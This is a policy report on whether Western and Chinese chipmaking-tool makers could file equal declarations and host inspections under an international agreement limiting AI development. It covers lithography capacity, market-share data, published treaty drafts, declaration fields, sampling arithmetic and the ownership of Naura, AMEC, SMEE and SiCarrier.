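# Reciprocal declarations and inspections of Western and Chinese chipmaking equipment makers

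## Chipmaking tools, their makers and the case for counting them

A chipmaking tool is a machine that carries out one of the steps in turning a disc of silicon into computer chips. The factories that use these machines are called fabs, and the companies that build them are called toolmakers. Some proposals for international agreements to limit AI development would require governments to know how many of these machines exist and where they are, because nobody can make advanced AI chips without them. For decades a small group of American, Dutch and Japanese companies built nearly all of the important ones. China now has its own toolmakers, and a count that left them out would miss a growing share of the machines. This report examines whether Chinese and Western toolmakers could report their output and admit inspectors on the same terms. No government has set up such a scheme, and few people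 have written about it directly.

### How the machines make a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. It can have up to 100 layers and take hundreds of process steps to make, according to *How microchips are made*, an introduction by the Dutch toolmaker ASML. A silicon disc, called a wafer, moves from machine to machine and goes through much the same cycle for each layer. Li (2023) describes this cycle in order in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*.

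A deposition tool first coats the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating, called resist, over the film. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a plate that holds the circuit pattern, and its lenses or mirrors shrink that pattern onto the resist. The light changes the resist chemically, so part of it washes away and the rest serves as a stencil. An etching tool cuts the pattern into the material below, using gases (dry etching) or chemical baths (wet etching). An ion implanter may then fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which helps create the transistors.

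Polishing tools flatten the wafer dozens of times during production, according to a 2025 industry analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Measurement and inspection machines check the wafer for errors between steps. Applied Materials' *Technical Glossary* lists one inspection after the resist is developed and another after etching.

Lithography gets the most attention because it limits how small the features on a chip can be. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres, which almost every material absorbs, so they need mirrors instead of lenses. They produce this light by using a laser to vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin a second. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) put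 the price of an EUV machine at $150–400 million.

A fab without EUV can still print fine features by exposing the same layer two to four times with a DUV machine. This technique, multi-patterning, costs more and spoils more chips, but it works. SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, sold chips of the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 without any EUV machines. A count meant to cover AI chips must therefore include DUV machines as well as EUV machines.

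### The eight companies

The Dutch company ASML builds lithography machines and is the only supplier of EUV models. Applied Materials, an American company, has the broadest range, with tools for deposition, etching, ion implantation, polishing and measurement. Lam Research, also American, concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, makes machines that apply and develop photoresist, along with etching, deposition and cleaning tools. It is "Western" only in the sense that Japan coordinates its export controls with the United States.

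Naura, based in Beijing, is the largest Chinese toolmaker and sells etching, deposition and cleaning equipment. It ranked fifth in the world by 2025 sales, behind the four companies above, according to figures from the Japanese research firm Global Net reported in China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). But TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks KLA, an American maker of measurement tools, fifth.

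AMEC, of Shanghai, mainly makes etching tools and entered one branch of the deposition market in 2024. SMEE, also of Shanghai, makes lithography machines. CSET found that SMEE had reached only 4% of the market for i-line machines, which print older and coarser chips. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company founded in 2021, is the newest of the four and offers etching, deposition and measurement tools.

China has dozens of equipment makers besides these four, about ten of them developing lithography machines, according to the secretary-general of a Chinese equipment association in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*. Hwatsing, a Tianjin company, is a conspicuous omission from the four. China's largest share of any major category of fab tool is in polishing, and CSET credits that share almost entirely to Hwatsing. Mergers may eventually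 reduce the number of firms, as Naura and AMEC both bought controlling stakes in smaller toolmakers in May 2026.

### Why count machines at all

Training and running large AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few fabs that cannot work without chipmaking tools. These tools account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

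Machines are also far easier to count than chips. According to Li, the industry shipped 1.15 trillion chips in 2021. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new and 27 used lithography machines in 2025.

One can calculate the maximum number of chips from the number of machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres give most of the figures needed. ASML shipped 129 immersion DUV machines in 2024 (these place a layer of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image). If Chinese buyers took 70% of them, they got about 90. Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it never stops. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so finest layers need two to four exposures each, so a wafer needs roughly 90 to 120 exposures. Ninety machines could then finish around two million wafers a year on their own. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate several million, which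 is plausible if simpler machines print the coarser layers.

No fab runs at that pace, and the same machines also print chips that have nothing to do with AI. Fedasiuk and Torres also have a reason to emphasize capacity, because they are arguing for tighter export controls. But even a loose upper limit is useful for an agreement that limits AI chips, because the parties then know the most AI chips an undeclared machine could make.

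Chipmaking machines also last a long time. ASML sold 38 used machines in 2024 and 27 in 2025, so there is a working second-hand market. Fedasiuk and Torres expect China's several hundred DUV machines to run indefinitely with maintenance about every six months. A machine missed in this year's count will keep making chips for many years, so a count has to cover existing machines as well as new ones.

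Lithography machines are the easiest chipmaking tools to count. *Semiconductor Fabs I*, an essay on a web forum, puts the number of tools in a single fab at hundreds to thousands, and most of those are etching, deposition and other machines that cost much less than lithography machines and come from many more suppliers. Chinese toolmakers have grown fastest in these categories.

### What Western sales records miss

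When foreign companies supplied nearly all of China's chipmaking tools, their sales records were close to a complete list of the country's machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, used toolmakers' sales data to show that ASML sold most of its immersion DUV machines to China in 2024, and that most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue that year came from state-owned enterprises.

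Those order books cover a shrinking part of the total. In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, written for CSET, Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) calculated China's share of the world market. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reported the Chinese-made share of equipment in China's fabs. Lee (2026), in the South Korean Electronic Times article *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, attributed the installed share to the Chinese analysts Jiwei and also gave a share of spending.

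| Chinese share in 2025 | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 0.2% | World sales revenue (Dohmen and Feldgoise) |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | World sales revenue |
| Deposition | 9.8% | World sales revenue |
| Polishing | 12.6% | World sales revenue |
| New tools bought by fabs in China | about 23% | Money spent that year (Lee) |
| Tools installed at fabs in China | about 35%, up from about 25% in 2024 | Equipment already in place (Wang, Lee) |

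Chinese toolmakers have low world shares partly because they sell mostly at home. The shares are based on revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights, which fills gaps with public information and modelling. CSET notes that the data do not show where a sale took place and leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. The shares come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, which, according to its documentation, assigns each company the nationality of its ultimate parent's headquarters. Mattson Technology, an American firm with a Beijing owner, therefore counts as Chinese. The shares can still serve as a guide to market strength, but they do not count machines.

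The 35% looks closer to what an inspector would want, but it is hard to accept as stated. If Chinese fabs scrapped nothing in 2025, their stock of installed machines would have had to grow by about 15% for the Chinese share to rise from 25% to 35%, even if every new machine was Chinese. If only half were, the stock would have had to grow by two-thirds. Yet Chinese toolmakers received only about 23% of that year's spending. Their machines tend to be cheaper, so their share of the machines bought would be higher than that, but probably not high enough to explain the rise.

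The figure may describe recent purchases, or only some kinds of tool. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, credited the same number to the China Semiconductor Industry Association and described it as the share of equipment in use.

Van Gerven also gave a domestic share of 18% for lithography, which is even harder to reconcile with the other figures and must measure something other than share of spending. China accounts for about 37% of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment, according to the trade body SEMI, cited in Xinzhixun's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). If China's share of lithography spending were similar, and Chinese firms took 18% of it, they would hold 6 or 7% of the world lithography market. Dohmen and Feldgoise put their share at 0.2%. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, likewise put Chinese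 lithography at five machines a year against ASML's 130, though the ASML figure can cover only part of its range.

The spending figure is better supported. Xinzhixun cites a separate research company, MIR, which found that Chinese firms' share of spending on tools for making (as opposed to packaging) chips rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. That share will probably keep rising. Beijing has been telling chipmakers that at least half the equipment in any new capacity must be Chinese, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The rule is unpublished, so Reuters relied on three unnamed people. Officials relax it for the most advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not yet fully available, but one of the sources said the eventual aim is 100%.

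The West also knows less than it once did about its own machines in China. Reuters reported that Naura developed replacement parts for Lam Research equipment that Lam could no longer service after the export restrictions of 2023. When a toolmaker stops visiting a machine, it loses its best evidence that the machine still runs or remains where it was delivered. Customs records are a poor substitute. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift* showed that in 2025 China imported more chipmaking equipment from Singapore and Malaysia than from the United States, although American companies remained a vital source of its advanced tools. Customs records also omit shipments within China, such as those from a Shanghai factory to a Shanghai fab.

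### Declarations, inspections and what "the same terms" could mean

An agreement would try to close these gaps with declarations, which are formal reports to the other parties or to an inspectorate of what a company built, shipped, holds and scrapped. Their terms need careful definition. ASML gives its 2025 sales as 535 systems in its annual report and as 327 lithography systems in its results, presumably because the larger figure includes measurement and inspection machines. Both numbers are correct, and ASML could report either under a treaty that required only a count of "machines sold".

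Inspectors then check the declaration. In a routine inspection, they visit a declared site under agreed rules, for instance to compare the serial numbers in Naura's assembly hall with its list. A party can also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a place where it suspects a violation, such as an undeclared warehouse.

Managed access is a set of rules that let the host cover or withhold sensitive things while still answering the inspectors' question. ASML might drape a sheet over the optics of an EUV machine and leave the serial plate showing. Under portal monitoring, inspectors stay outside the factory and continuously check what leaves through its gates. This works better for lithography machines, which are bulky and few, than for small tools that leave by the hundred.

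Diplomats could agree to apply declarations and inspections "equally" and still mean different things by the word, so equal terms here means that Western and Chinese toolmakers follow the same rules. If every toolmaker had to declare each lithography machine it sold, ASML would have filed 327 entries for 2025 and SMEE perhaps a handful, under the same rule.

Equal burden means that each side undergoes the same amount of inspection. If each hosted twenty visits a year, for example, inspectors could visit the main assembly plants of the four Western companies several times each and still leave many of China's dozens of toolmakers unvisited.

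Equal effect means the same cost and the same loss of secrecy. If both sides had to name their buyers, ASML would give away little, because the industry already knows who its largest customers are. But a list of Naura's customers could help American officials choose new names for the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. To make the effect equal, negotiators might have to give Naura different rules from ASML, letting it report its buyers in code or only to an inspectorate that keeps the names from governments.

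## Treaty designs: what toolmakers would declare and inspectors would check

Nobody has published a declaration form for toolmakers. Researchers who design AI agreements have concentrated on AI chips and the data centres that house them, and they discuss oversight of chipmaking tools mostly as a way to prevent secret chip production. But their proposals for toolmakers have become more demanding. In 2023 they proposed monitoring lithography sales. By the end of 2025 they had drafted a full treaty that would give the United States and China a veto over every sale of a tool for making AI chips.

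### From watching sales to approving them

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to check who is training large AI models. Inspectors would examine a random sample of AI chips, so they would need a directory of every AI chip and its owner. The directory would start at the fabs, where an international consortium would monitor every plant that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. There were fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023. A secret fab would make the directory incomplete, and Shavit suggested that other countries could detect one by monitoring the supply of lithography equipment.

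That suggestion appears only in a parenthesis, and it works only if the secret fab has to buy its machines from a company that outsiders can watch. ASML's order book might reveal a hidden Chinese fab full of ASML machines, but not one equipped by SMEE.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, worked out much more of the detail in an appendix. Governments would tell an international organisation where their chipmaking machines are, with the specifications and identifiers of each, and would keep the list up to date. Baker then went through the ways a government might cheat and matched each with a countermeasure:

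- If a declared fab hides extra machines, inspectors search for unlisted ones, compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms, and watch the gates for machines or components coming in.
- If a government builds a secret fab, inspectors look through suppliers' sales for purchases that nobody declared.
- If an owner only pretends to scrap a machine, an inspector who attends the destruction will notice.

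Toolmakers would report their machines and let inspectors monitor procurement. Baker added that inspectors could "perhaps" also use cameras and portal monitoring at suppliers' factories, but only for highly centralised suppliers. Even a neutrally worded condition like this could put cameras at ASML's factories but not at Naura's, because ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, while Naura has competitors in everything it makes.

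Baker tentatively judged the whole system highly reliable but called it "not a policy suggestion". Baker meant to show that methods with a track record in nuclear arms control could also track AI chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, listed dozens of possible measures and estimated how soon each could be ready. Important production sites would register with a central verifier, and firms would document every transfer of components along the chip supply chain. Inspectors would visit fabs, audit their inventories and interview employees. Scher and Thiergart thought these inspections highly feasible within a year.

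Scher and Thiergart gave a lower rating, medium feasibility in one to three years, to tracking the supply chain from raw materials to EUV machines, and left the details to future work. A medium rating meant that tracking would require some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. The category combines EUV machines with raw materials and clean-room parts, so the rating is a poor guide to how hard it would be to track the machines alone. They also had little confidence in most of their estimates, all of which assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks.

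Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the strictest rules for toolmakers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to halt progress toward AI that far surpasses humans, and the paper contains a complete draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article VI would forbid members to sell or transfer AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the coalition's technical body authorises and tracks the transfer.

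Members can normally expect approval to sell each other chips, but not tools. Every tool transfer needs the consensus of an Executive Council, which considers how likely the recipient is to divert the machine or leave the agreement. For buyers outside the agreement, there is a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues explain that the rules are stricter for tools because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a machine can keep producing chips for many more. Without the stricter rules, a country could join, build up its fabs and then withdraw.

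The rule covers transfers within a member country as well as between members, and the council's first two members are the United States and China. Naura would therefore need US consent to sell an etching machine to an AI chip fab elsewhere in Beijing, and Applied Materials would need Chinese consent to supply such a fab in Arizona. Although the terms are equal, they would probably favor the United States. If each government used its veto freely, both sides would be left with the fabs they already have, and China's are less advanced.

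The draft also has a large gap in its definitions. It does not restrict members from selling each other equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips, but the same immersion lithography machine can print both kinds. A toolmaker could therefore escape Article VI by selling to a fab that says it makes phone chips, unless an annex counts every sufficiently capable machine as AI equipment.

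Few other proposals go as far. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that only two included export controls on fab equipment. Its monitoring categories include chip registries and fab inspections, but not a registry of chipmaking tools. The fab inspections can also have a different purpose. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), one of the eight, inspectors visit fabs to check whether the chips contain whatever controls the parties have agreed on.

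Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking chips is enough for now, because so few companies can make advanced chips or the EUV machines needed to produce them. If dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, they expect that smaller and simpler secret fabs could supply the chips for it, and they argue that tracking chipmaking equipment as well would then strengthen the controls. But they did not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and they concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical ones do. These are most of the difficulties that an agreement covering both ASML and SMEE would face.

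*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends avoiding the difficulty by keeping the supply chain narrow. Governments would let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime, leaving fewer fabs to monitor. This is sensible advice about Western exports, but it does not cover the machines China builds for itself.

### One form for eight companies

The closest thing to a template is the AI chip register in Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues. Each country would list the type, quantity, location and serial numbers of its chips within 120 days, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. A version for toolmakers could have one entry per machine, with nine fields in each.

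| Field | What the toolmaker enters | What inspectors compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Product name and type of tool | The machine and the sales catalogue |
| Serial number | A permanent number for the machine and for each major subsystem | The plates on the machine |
| Capability | Measured performance, such as wavelength, smallest feature and wafers per hour for lithography | The acceptance test at the fab |
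| Build date | The day the machine passed its factory test | The factory's test log |
| Customer | Buyer and end user, in code if necessary | The fab's own receipt |
| Site | Building, floor and position | A visit, or service records |
| Upgrades | Every change that affects a capability figure, with its date | Service records and shipments of parts |
| Resale | New owner and new site, before the machine moves | Declarations from both owners |
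| Scrapping | Date, method and witness | A destruction certificate |

All eight companies could fill in this declaration, since any firm that tests and ships large machines needs most of the information to run its business. They would object most to naming their customers. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study of how to detect tampering in chip production, recommends neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-protecting ways to share data. Such a verifier could hold the key linking customer codes to names.

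The site field has to identify the specific building, not just the address, and mention any link that carries wafers between it and another fab. According to SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter on the chip industry, an overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC fabs, which makes them effectively one factory. American regulators treat them as separate, and only one, which works on advanced chips, is on the Entity List. If the form recorded only the name of the receiving fab, a machine could go to the unlisted building and process wafers from the listed one.

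The toolmaker's knowledge starts to go out of date after the sale. Export controls have the same weakness. They assume that someone can verify what happens to a product after it leaves the seller, but as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, they provide no way to do so.

Service records help fill the gap. ASML's immersion machines need specialised maintenance from the company, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated China's fleet would deteriorate significantly within a year without it. But toolmakers would have the fewest records for the machines that matter most, because Western engineers may not be allowed to service them. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools anyway.

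Declarations need a separate field for upgrades because a machine can become more capable without moving. Fedasiuk and Torres worry about China's ability to upgrade older lithography machines as well as its ability to buy them. A declaration that recorded only each machine's capability at sale would gradually become inaccurate.

### Deciding what counts as a machine

Some of the hardest questions are about what should get its own entry in a declaration. A lithography machine is fairly easy to recognise, but an etching or deposition tool often consists of several process chambers around one robot that moves the wafers. A fab might buy the frame with four chambers and add two more a year later. One company could truthfully declare this as one machine and another as six.

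IAPS defines chipmaking equipment to include components as well as whole machines, which makes sense for export controls but would be unworkable for counting. A better rule would be to count each frame as one machine and list its chambers under it, each with its own number, so that an added chamber would be an upgrade rather than a new machine.

Another reason to number major subsystems is that, if the form covered only complete machines, a toolmaker could ship one as parts and let the fab assemble it. The parties could choose a short list of subsystems that are hard to replace, such as the light source, lenses or mirrors, and wafer stage of a lithography machine. Scher and colleagues would ban the salvage or resale of components from scrapped AI chip hardware without permission. The same rule would make sense for tools, but it would be a nuisance for honest companies because fabs constantly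 need spare parts.

ASML refurbishes and resells used machines. If it declared them as newly built, they would be counted twice. A used machine should therefore keep its original serial number and enter the company's stock as a purchase. Independent dealers also refurbish tools, so they would have to file the form too, although none of them is among the eight companies.

Prototypes are more contentious. New lithography tools take years to become commercially viable, as CNAS notes, so a laboratory prototype does not increase the number of chips a country can make. But it is the earliest sign that the country may soon need fewer foreign machines. Asia Times reports that China is developing its own EUV machines, and the Chinese government would probably regard the project's progress as a state secret.

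The parties could require toolmakers to declare a machine only once it processes wafers for sale. This would protect early research but leave nearly finished machines undeclared. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. Its Article VIII restricts research that advances the manufacture of AI chips, so a new lithography prototype might be illegal before anyone had to declare it.

### Checking the numbers

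An invented toolmaker shows how inspectors might use the form. It begins the year with 40 finished machines in stock, and then declares that it built 1,000, shipped 960 and scrapped 10. The machine balance gives the number it should have left:

40 + 1,000 − 960 − 10 = 70

Inspectors count the machines in the warehouse. If the company declared 70, a count of 70 is consistent with the declaration, but if inspectors find only 64, the company has to explain what happened to the other six. Inspectors need to see only the machines and their serial plates, so the company reveals few secrets.

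Inspectors must then check whether the machines are where the company declared them to be. The company has listed 1,000 machines built that year, some now in its warehouse and most in customers' fabs. The inspectors pick serial numbers at random and go to look for those machines.

If M machines out of N are not where they should be, a single random check has a probability of 1 − M/N of missing the problem. The probability that n checks all miss it is about (1 − M/N)ⁿ. Inspectors who want to find at least one missing machine with probability p therefore need the following number of checks, where ln is the natural logarithm:

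n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Shavit derived a longer version of this formula for AI chips, with extra terms for the length of a training run and for the chance that a particular chip saved evidence of it. These terms are unnecessary for tools, because a machine is either at its declared site or not.

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.9, about 45 checks are enough to catch a company with 50 missing machines. If only 10 are missing, inspectors need about 230. The formula slightly overstates these numbers because it allows for checking the same machine twice. If inspectors never repeat a check, they need 44 checks in the first case and 205 in the second. But they would have to check 900 of the 1,000 machines for a 90% chance of finding a single missing one.

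The parties must therefore decide how many missing machines of each type they can tolerate. Going by Fedasiuk and Torres's figures, one immersion lithography machine running nonstop could do all the exposures for roughly 20,000 to 27,000 wafers of 7-nanometre chips a year. Ten hidden machines could handle up to about a quarter of a million. Ten missing etching machines would matter much less, because a fab needs many of them alongside all its other equipment. Inspectors could reasonably check nearly every advanced lithography machine and a small sample of the other tools.

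Even the larger samples are small compared with the samples inspectors would need for chips. Shavit estimated that detecting a large training run anywhere in the world could take about 232 inspectors and 232,000 chip inspections a year. But a tool inspection would be slower, because chips can be sent to a neutral site, while inspectors have to go to a lithography machine, which is usually in the clean room of a company that did not build it.

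The sample is useful only if the host cannot prepare for it. Baker recommends short notice and random timing, and suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period, so that an operator cannot always claim to have just shipped the ones inspectors ask for. The same rule could apply to tools in warehouses.

Video calls would be cheaper than visits, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a host can stage or manipulate them, for example with AI-generated footage. A host could also move a serial plate from one machine to another, so inspectors should check the serial numbers on the subsystems too.

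ASML has sold few enough EUV machines that inspectors could check them all. Such inspections might have helped in a dispute between ASML and the US government. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives in meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied this. Asia Times, citing Bloomberg, dates the start of the meetings to April 2026.

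If a register had existed, inspectors could have checked by serial number whether each machine was at its declared site. A missing machine would have supported Lutnick's suspicion. If every machine had been in place, Washington would have had to consider other explanations, such as a machine assembled from parts or built in China, or accept that its suspicion was wrong.

### Machines that nobody declared

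Suppose the invented toolmaker actually built 1,050 machines and shipped 1,010, but left the same 50 machines out of both declared figures. The declared numbers would still balance, because the warehouse would hold 70 machines either way (40 + 1,050 − 1,010 − 10 = 70).

Sampling would not reveal undeclared machines either, because inspectors draw serial numbers from the company's list, and a machine that is not on the list cannot be selected. They could check all 1,000 declared machines, find every one in place and still know nothing about the other 50. Baker describes the same weakness in early nuclear inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

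To find such machines, inspectors need records that the toolmaker did not write. Each fab could declare the tools it receives, and inspectors could compare its list with the toolmakers' lists. If a fab reports a machine that no toolmaker declared, somebody has made a mistake or lied. Inspectors might also find a machine that is on neither list during a walk through the fab. But if the toolmaker and the fab agree to hide a machine in a secret building, their lists will still match.

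Component purchases provide another check. Suppose each of the invented company's machines contains one laser, and its suppliers declare that they sold it 1,090 lasers during the year. Its stock of lasers grew by 20, and it sent customers another 20 as spares. That leaves 1,050 lasers, enough for 50 more machines than it declared.

The company could easily explain away the discrepancy by saying it had supplied 70 spares rather than 20, unless the fabs' repair records contradicted it. The method works best when the supplier is in another country and has no reason to protect the toolmaker. It is much weaker if the toolmaker makes its own lasers or buys them from a firm controlled by the same government. Suppliers' names are also commercially sensitive, so companies would resist handing them over.

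A determined government could falsify the toolmaker's, the fab's and the supplier's records together. Inspectors would then have to rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The records would still help, because falsifying them all would take more people, any of whom could make a mistake or talk.

### Where to set the capability threshold

An agreement could set a capability threshold and require entries only for tools above it, so it would not need full details of every old machine. The choice of threshold determines which companies do most of the declaring.

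The simplest threshold would cover only EUV lithography. Scher and colleagues single out EUV machines as an important input to monitor, and inspectors could easily agree on what counts as one. ASML would declare every EUV machine it sold, while Chinese toolmakers would have nothing to declare. The threshold would also miss the immersion machines that SMIC uses to make 7-nanometre chips.

If the parties had lowered the threshold to include immersion lithography, ASML would have had 129 more machines to declare for 2024. SMEE would have nothing to declare until it sold an immersion machine. Even if the threshold covered all lithography, ASML would have far more to declare than SMEE.

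SMEE might still lose more than ASML from the arrangement. ASML advertises what its machines can do, so filling in the capability field would reveal little new. When SMEE filed its first entry above the threshold, it would tell Washington that China could build such a machine, how well the machine worked and possibly who had bought it. If sales above the threshold also needed the consent of an Executive Council, SMEE would have to ask the United States for permission to sell its first advanced machine. ASML would need permission for new sales too, but hundreds of its machines would already be running.

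Sampling rules can be just as lopsided. Suppose inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a problem if 5% of a company's machines are missing. For the 327 lithography machines that ASML sold in 2025, they would need to check 43, or about 13%. If a company had sold only five machines, the smallest possible loss would be one, and inspectors would have to check all five to have a 90% chance of detecting it. Both sides could object if SMEE were that company, SMEE because inspectors had checked its entire output and ASML because it had received eight times as many visits.

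Adding etching and deposition tools would make the two sides' declarations more balanced. Chinese companies are much stronger in these tools than in lithography, so Naura and AMEC would have substantial declarations to make alongside Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. But no single figure separates advanced etching tools from ordinary ones as clearly as wavelength separates EUV from DUV. Negotiators would have to argue over several measures of performance, and inspectors would have many more machines to track.

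A compromise would use two levels of detail. Toolmakers would give the model, serial number and site of every machine in the agreed categories, and complete the other fields only for machines above the threshold. SMEE would then start filing declarations and receiving inspectors while its machines were still too coarse to raise concern, so its first inspection would not involve its most sensitive product. It would still have to reveal an advanced machine eventually, and Beijing might refuse the arrangement for that reason alone.

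## Company records: ownership and what each maker already discloses

Six of the eight companies are publicly traded and already publish some of what a declaration would cover, such as annual sales and the value of their inventory. SMEE and SiCarrier are not known to be publicly traded, so outsiders know least about them. SMEE is China's established lithography company, and SiCarrier is the toolmaker closest to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company.

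### What the public can already read

| Company | Owners | Shares trade in | Output figures open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Many investors, none in control | Amsterdam and New York | Machines sold, by type; revenue by region |
| Applied Materials | Many investors, none in control | New York | Revenue by region, no machine count |
| Lam Research | Many investors, none in control | New York | Revenue by region, no machine count |
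| Tokyo Electron | Many investors, none in control | Tokyo | Revenue by region, no machine count |
| Naura | City of Beijing in control | Shenzhen | Chinese rules call for units made, sold and in stock |
| AMEC | State investors hold the largest stakes, none in control | Shanghai | Same rules as Naura |
| SMEE | Mostly state-backed investors | Unlisted | No duty to publish an annual report |
| SiCarrier | City of Shenzhen | Unlisted | No duty to publish an annual report |

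Of the four Western companies, only ASML publishes a count of its machines. The Chinese rules, as written, come closer to a machine balance. China's securities regulator tells listed manufacturers to report the physical volume they produced and sold during the year and held in stock at the end of it. With the previous year's closing stock, these figures would supply every term in the balance except the number of machines scrapped.

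The figures are too coarse for an inspector. A company may combine very different machines in one total, and it may leave out state or commercial secrets if it explains the omission. Toolmakers also tend to count process chambers instead of machines. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in the journal American Affairs, puts Naura's installed base at 3,000 etching chambers and AMEC's at more than 5,000 at the end of 2024. If AMEC's machines had two to six chambers each, 5,000 chambers could be anywhere from about 830 to 2,500 machines.

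Public reports are even less useful for the customer field. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but let it withhold the name. Chinese rules require companies to disclose the combined share of their five largest customers, but only encourage naming them.

Chinese firms have also become warier of foreign researchers. The essay reports that the Chinese semiconductor industry association advised its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners. China's commerce ministry later put the research firm TechInsights on its list of unreliable entities, after TechInsights reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made Huawei's designs through a third party. CSET's market share figures for Chinese toolmakers depend on TechInsights data, so they may become less reliable.

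### Who owns Naura, AMEC and SMEE

Beijing's city government controls Naura through Beijing Electronics Holding, which it owns. The holding company and a subsidiary together held about 43% of Naura's shares at the end of 2023. The national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, held a smaller stake.

AMEC has no controlling shareholder. Its two largest shareholders at the end of 2023 were a Shanghai city investment company, with about 15%, and a subsidiary of the Big Fund, with about 13%. Those stakes give the state strong influence over shareholder votes but no majority. AMEC depends on official goodwill for funding and on state-backed fabs for orders, but it is not an arm of government in the way SiCarrier is.

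State-backed investors, including the industrial group Shanghai Electric, have held most of SMEE. SMEE publishes no audited list of shareholders, so an exact percentage would have to come from company-registry entries. The company has also been reorganizing. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, SMEE was about three years late with its first lithography machine for 28-nanometre chips, and the authorities no longer wanted to depend on one company. The essay says SMEE now keeps part of the lithography business, while a firm called Yuliangsheng leads on immersion machines and a spin-off called AMIES makes lithography machines for packaging chips.

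According to the essay, SMEE and SiCarrier each own half of AMIES. No other account confirms that split, but the restructuring did happen. TrendForce's *China's Lithography Push* (2026) reported that SMEE had given up its stake in a Shanghai subsidiary and that AMIES had become the sole shareholder, with committed capital of 228.5 million yuan.

AMIES's spin-off from SMEE would complicate a declaration. AMIES celebrated the delivery of its 500th lithography machine in August 2025, while still a new company, so SMEE presumably built many of the 500 before the spin-off. If a treaty named SMEE but not AMIES, those machines could be left out of the count even if nobody hid them. The treaty should therefore require any company that assembles tools to declare them, and a spin-off should inherit the serial numbers of the machines it takes over.

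The essay is also unclear about who made the 28-nanometre machine that SMIC began testing in 2025. In one passage it is SMEE's long-delayed system, while elsewhere SMIC is testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng. These may be two machines, or one that either company might declare.

### SiCarrier and Huawei

Yicai Global (2025) traced SiCarrier's formal ownership through the company registry. Shenzhen Shenxinheng Technology Investment owns all of SiCarrier, and Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group owns all of Shenxinheng. The group's annual report for 2022, *2022 年度报告* (2023), lists Shenzhen's state-assets commission as its sole shareholder.

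In that annual report, the group describes several of its chip investments but never mentions SiCarrier, which had been founded in August 2021 and has registered capital of 1.5 billion yuan. The group's consolidated accounts also don't look like those of a toolmaker's parent. They show revenue of 40 million yuan for the year and inventories of about 1 million yuan, probably less than the cost of a single large chipmaking machine.

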